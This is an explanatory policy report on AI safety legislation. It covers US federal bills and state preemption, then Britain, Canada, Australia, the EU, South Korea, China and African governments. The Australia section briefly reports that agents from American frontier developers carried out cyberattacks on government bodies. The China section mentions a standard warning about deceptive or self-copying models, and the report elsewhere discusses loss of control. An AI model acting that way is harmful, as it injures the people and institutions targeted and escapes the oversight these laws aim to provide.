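John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that a bill might appear the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators also had not settled how much power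 the government would have to block a release.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, when Cruz told Everett and Gold there was still no bipartisan agreement. The negotiators never published a text, so it is impossible to tell how many state laws it would have overridden or whether preemption contributed to the deadlock. Maria Cantwell's opposition to a light-touch approach would have made the bill harder to pass even if the three had agreed.

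### The bills of December 2026

None of the three main federal bills in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act explicitly sets a minimum standard that states could exceed. The others are Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would license models, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

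The shift is much clearer among Democrats than Republicans. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, though Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte about her revision. Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his March framework, and he can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Preemption is also one of the main things companies want from a federal law. To become law before 2029, a bill will therefore probably need at least a limited ceiling.

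### What the patchwork costs

At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman said it was very difficult to imagine OpenAI complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Supporters of preemption add that compliance would be even harder for start-ups.

State rules for frontier models are so far much closer to a single set, because New York copied much of California's law and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The argument about start-ups is also weak for these laws, since most duties in both apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It is stronger for laws like Colorado's original one, which also covered businesses that merely used AI to make decisions about people.

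A useful estimate would separate the cost of regulation itself from the added cost of complying with more than one state's law. Suppose that complying with California's law costs a developer $5 million a year, and that New York's adds only $300,000 because the developer can reuse most of its documents. A federal law that replaced both and imposed the same duties as California's would save the developer $300,000. If the federal law also required yearly audits, as the FRONTIER Act does, the developer might pay more than it does under the two state laws.

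Those figures are invented because good ones are hard to find. Neither Trump's order nor the R Street essay estimates compliance costs. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, projected that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. But that forecast covered privacy rules for businesses of every kind, so it is poor evidence about a handful of AI developers. Bullock calls SB 53 non-burdensome because every frontier developer already publishes similar safety protocols. That is plausible, but he doesn't give a figure either.

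A congressional committee could easily get better evidence by asking the largest developers how many staff hours they spend complying with each state law, what work they have to duplicate, and whether they have delayed a product in any state because of its rules. Until someone produces that evidence, high compliance costs are a weak reason to override the frontier laws in particular.

### Interstate commerce

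A frontier model is the same product in every state, so a strict California rule can affect a user in Texas who cannot vote in California. The R Street essay argues that states should therefore not regulate frontier models beyond their borders. Trump's order makes a constitutional version of this argument, that some state laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce.

The constitutional version of the argument looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs lived elsewhere. The Court was mainly concerned with laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not favour California businesses, and several of the companies it burdens most have their headquarters in the state.

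Opponents of state laws prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. But the law struck down in *Pike* required a grower to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. Bullock doubts that judges would overrule a legislature's view that a safety law is worth having.

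The democratic complaint is more persuasive than the legal one. Texans can reasonably object to living under California's choices. Congress can answer this objection by writing a national rule, since Texans vote for members of Congress. A moratorium answers it less well, because Californians would lose their own rule and get no national one.

### States as testing grounds

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. AI law has worked this way to some extent. SB 53 became the model for New York's law and for parts of the FRONTIER Act. Colorado's less successful law never took effect, and the state legislature replaced it in a few weeks. Congress would have found a similar mistake in federal law much harder to correct.

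But states are poor places to test protection against catastrophes. A dangerous model can do harm far outside the state that regulated it badly, and such disasters are too rare for anyone to compare states' results. Congress can learn more from states about smaller questions, such as which definition of an incident produces useful reports. California's first summary of incidents is due in 2027, so a ceiling enacted before then would set the national rule before legislators had seen the data.

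A ceiling matters more the longer Congress takes to revise it, and few AI bills reach a vote. Even the June draft's three-year limit is long for AI. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that models can complete would double ten times in that period, a roughly thousandfold increase. A ceiling could be safer if Congress let states act again whenever the federal regulator missed a deadline to update its rules.

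State laws also cannot fully make up for federal inaction, because states have no intelligence agencies to assess foreign models and cannot negotiate with China. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Such a request does not necessarily mean that state officials want federal law to override their own.

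### Why opposition crossed party lines

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Many conservatives object to Washington overruling elected state governments, and some also distrust large technology companies. Liberals wanted to keep state rules on discrimination and consumer protection. Parents' groups in both camps feared losing laws on chatbots, and Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's law against imitating musicians' voices.

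Tying the ban to broadband funds gave Republicans another reason to object. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the money, while California and New York could refuse it and keep their laws. The ban might therefore have restrained Republican states more than the Democratic states it was aimed at.

Some Republicans had not noticed the moratorium in the House bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said after voting for the bill that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it. If she had, the bill would have failed.

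These groups could cooperate easily because the moratorium offered none of them anything in exchange for the state laws they wanted to keep. A bill that exempted child safety and set strong federal duties might satisfy parents' groups and some safety advocates, but not conservatives who object to federal control itself. Civil rights groups would also have little reason to support it if it overrode state anti-discrimination laws.

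## The debate in other countries

Most governments cannot easily regulate frontier developers, because nearly all these companies are headquartered in the United States or China. Some governments have passed laws anyway, while others have announced binding rules and then withdrawn or delayed them. The table compares six jurisdictions on how politicians presented the issue, where the main argument took place, what they proposed and what became law.

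| | Leading frame | Main venue | Main proposal | Law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Catastrophic risk in 2023, opportunity in 2025, loss of control in late 2026 | International summits and ministers' offices | A bill on the most powerful models | No frontier AI law; a cybersecurity bill is in Parliament |
| Canada | Present harms, then economic opportunity | A House of Commons committee | Duties for "high-impact" systems | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
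| Australia | Present harms, then economic opportunity | A public consultation | Ten mandatory guardrails | The government dropped the guardrails in December 2025 |
| European Union | Product safety and fundamental rights | Closed talks between EU institutions | Binding duties, or codes of conduct | AI Act, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| South Korea | Economic opportunity and public trust | The National Assembly | One general AI law | AI Basic Act, with safety duties above 10^26 operations |
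| China | Control of content, with frontier risk added later | Party and state agencies | Official checks before release, later a general law | Binding rules on public AI services, but no general AI law |

### Britain's missing bill

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators rather than pass a new law. That November it hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where the United States, China and other governments signed a joint declaration. Wasil and Durgin quote the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration did not commit any government to legislation, which made it easier for rival governments to sign.

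Companies at the summit also agreed to let governments test new models before release. By the following spring, the new AI Safety Institute had been unable to get access to some models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

The House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated in February 2024 also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate the market, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Developers of open and closed models each wanted rules that suited them, and officials depended on both for expertise. The peers asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. They also wanted more openness in the technology ministry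 and the safety institute. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes their phrase "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Capture can be inadvertent because officials who hear mostly from a few companies can come to share their assumptions without any improper pressure. The committee still supported mandatory safety tests for some models.

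Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the idea more vaguely. Ministers then kept postponing the bill. In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, transcribed by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had worked for the communications regulator Ofcom compared AI with the internet. The speaker said Britain had held back from regulating the internet because it wanted to encourage innovation, and that a few large companies had largely taken it over.

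Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in summer 2026, abolished the technology department. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of it had still not been reassigned. The same week, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

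The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, initially resisted calls for a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was overstating the law's effect. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. Copyright law also does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London.

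On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. He argued that laws are useless without experts to enforce them. But the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) can test a model only if the developer agrees.

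### Four positions in eight weeks

The British government chose to work through an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and water companies. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would consider using the bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. On 19 October they proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would supply the details.

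Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This reading is hostile but compatible with the government's description, because ministers can take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. How far the power reaches in practice will depend largely on the regulations.

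On 18 November the Commons committee that oversees the business department published a much more ambitious plan. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy. Britain has no legal definition of acceptable risk, no power to demand access to a model, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The committee also found weak controls on internal use, weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate compensation for victims. It recommended combining five approaches:

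- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention

American legislators have debated most of these remedies in separate bills. The British committee thought each would be inadequate alone.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham adopted the language of catastrophic risk on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but not a frontier AI bill.

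Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated them. He also rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, though the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become normal. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

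Developers have sometimes held products back from Europe. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But the main American chatbots are on sale there, under a law stricter than anything Britain has proposed. Britain is a smaller market and easier to abandon. A delay of some months seems plausible, but a complete withdrawal much less so. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

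Reynolds has a stronger case about testing. Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. That access is valuable, since the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. But if developers might withdraw access because Parliament passed a law, the committee was right that voluntary access is insecure.

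An international agreement would let countries avoid acting alone. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski of the think tank Chatham House argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control over AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. G20 declarations are not binding, so even a successful Manchester Compact would need national laws to enforce it.

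### Canada and Australia withdraw their proposals

In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but left the government to define most of those systems later.

Canada's House of Commons industry committee began hearings on the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in September 2023. Critics complained that ministers had consulted few people outside industry, that the act did not cover most government uses of AI, and that its enforcement official would work inside the ministry that promotes the industry. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments that autumn, including duties for general-purpose systems, so witnesses had to comment on a text that was still changing. Yoshua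 Bengio urged the committee to pass the law quickly and improve it later.

The committee spent much of 2024 stuck on the privacy sections. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, which also ended every unfinished government bill. The AI act had not lost a vote, but Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he would concentrate on economic benefits. Canada kept its 2023 voluntary code for developers and the AI safety institute it set up in 2024.

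Australia got as far as a detailed consultation. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. They would have applied to high-risk uses and to the most capable general-purpose models. The government asked whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a separate AI act.

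Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing law left any gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, and on a new AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding.

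The argument for using existing law is reasonable for a biased hiring program, which discrimination law already covers, but weaker for an autonomous agent. Breese reports that by October 2026, agents from American frontier developers had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Rules on testing and monitoring might have reduced the risk of such attacks, though Australian officials would have had to enforce the rules against companies in California.

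### Binding laws in Europe and South Korea

The European Union nearly exempted the most capable models from its AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal mainly regulated particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

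In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that untested rules would hold back European innovation.

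Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with American firms, had lobbied against strict duties for model developers. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Opponents replied that if developers had no duties, the small European firms building products on their models would have to answer for faults they could not see or fix. The argument was effective because it also appealed to people who wanted to help European business.

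The December 2023 compromise on the EU's AI Act kept binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, who must provide technical documentation and respect copyright. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy did get a role for codes, as companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it.

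The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. The duties have applied since August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act lets the Commission impose fines for breaking them. Europe has meanwhile relaxed other parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

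South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during a constitutional crisis. The assembly had impeached the president twelve days earlier and would impeach the acting president the next day. Legislators had merged 19 bills into one, and almost all of those present voted for it. Much of the act supports the industry, with provisions on data centres, training data and help for small firms, which probably made it easier for both main parties to accept the duties it also imposes.

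The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI, label AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices. If a model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets further criteria, its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

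South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, or a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties first gets an order to correct the problem, and risks the fine only if it ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Like California's threshold, South Korea's misses some of the most capable models. South Korea has shown that a single country can pass a frontier AI law, contrary to what Reynolds said, but it has not yet shown that it can make a foreign developer change its behaviour.

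### China adds frontier risk to content control

China had binding rules on chatbots before any Western country. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this process works much like licensing, though officials mainly check for forbidden content rather than dangerous abilities.

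A 2024 Chinese standard quoted by Wasil and Durgin requires providers to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. The standard also warns about deceptive or self-copying models, but it sets no comparable rule for them. Chinese officials had begun to discuss frontier risk by then, but their enforceable instructions were still about speech.

Frontier risk became more prominent in China in November 2026. On the 3rd, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 rules on public services do not. The essay in the party journal Qiushi that month, which warned of an intelligence explosion, gave such legislation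 political support. But China's cabinet had put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then removed it, so the promise of faster legislation is only moderate evidence that a law is coming.

China's debate is also harder to follow from outside. By the time a Chinese agency publishes a draft for comment, officials have usually settled the main disagreements in private. An essay in Qiushi shows what the leadership allows people to say, but not who argued against it.

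### What African governments say about AI safety

African governments mostly import frontier AI, so their policies show how countries with little influence over developers view AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied national AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They read each document and rated its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and, for strategies, its institutional detail.

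All the strategies put heavy emphasis on economic development. Their attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety in the national strategy | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Where governments discussed safety, they concentrated on near-term risks such as disinformation, biased software, privacy, cybercrime and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing risks, and Kenya's covers the power of large platforms. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of what they call structural risks, which include loss of human oversight, concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology.

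Politicians often gave safety less attention in their speeches than their governments did in their strategies. Of the nine countries that appear in both sets of documents, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) got a lower safety rating for their speeches than for their strategies, and only South Africa got a higher one. Ethiopia had the largest gap, with a medium to high rating for its strategy and a low one for its speeches. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

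One explanation is that governments short of money for schools and electricity treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right because some of the harms have already occurred, such as altered audio clips that helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Familiar harms also have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, whereas a single African government can do little about how an American company trains its models. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

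The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who do not report how often they agreed or give an exact rule for separating "medium" from "high". They left out some documents because of language problems. The countries they chose are among the continent's most active, since most African states have no AI strategy. The broad finding about near-term risks is credible because it holds in both strategies and speeches, but the position of any one country in the table is less certain.

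### Why countries differ

A wish to protect domestic developers would explain the French and German position in 2023 well, but not what other countries did. Italy signed the same paper without a developer of similar prominence. South Korea has several companies building large models, including Naver and LG, but still passed a law. Australia dropped its guardrails even though it has no leading developer to protect. Domestic companies may influence how strict a law is more than whether it passes, which would help explain Korea's very small fines.

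The type of legislature affects how proposals fail. Canada's government had no majority, so a slow committee and the prime minister's resignation were enough to end its bill. Britain's government has had a large majority since 2024 and could probably have passed a frontier AI bill at any time, but ministers never introduced one. In the EU, no single government could block the AI Act, so France, Germany and Italy had to bargain over it.

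Dependence on American companies seems to matter most in Britain, where a minister has given it as his reason for moving away from binding rules. It cannot explain much alone, because the EU and South Korea also rely on American models and have still passed binding laws. The EU can take a greater risk because few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people. Timing may matter just as much, since Britain, Canada and Australia all moved away from binding rules in 2025, after Trump returned to office. But Canada and Australia had also changed ministers, which might be enough to explain their shift.

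Six jurisdictions are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each explanation were a simple yes or no, the three would allow eight combinations, more than the number of cases. The cases also influence each other. South Korea and California both use the threshold from Biden's order, and every government reacted to ChatGPT and then to Trump. Six similar decisions could reflect one shared cause.

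Changes within a single country are somewhat more informative. Between July 2024 and December 2026, Britain's government went from promising a frontier AI law to rejecting one. The country kept the same parliamentary majority and remained dependent on American models throughout, so those two conditions alone cannot explain the change. The change of American president, the new prime minister or the growing value of early access to models might explain it. Records of what developers told British ministers would help to identify the cause, especially if any company had threatened to withhold a model.
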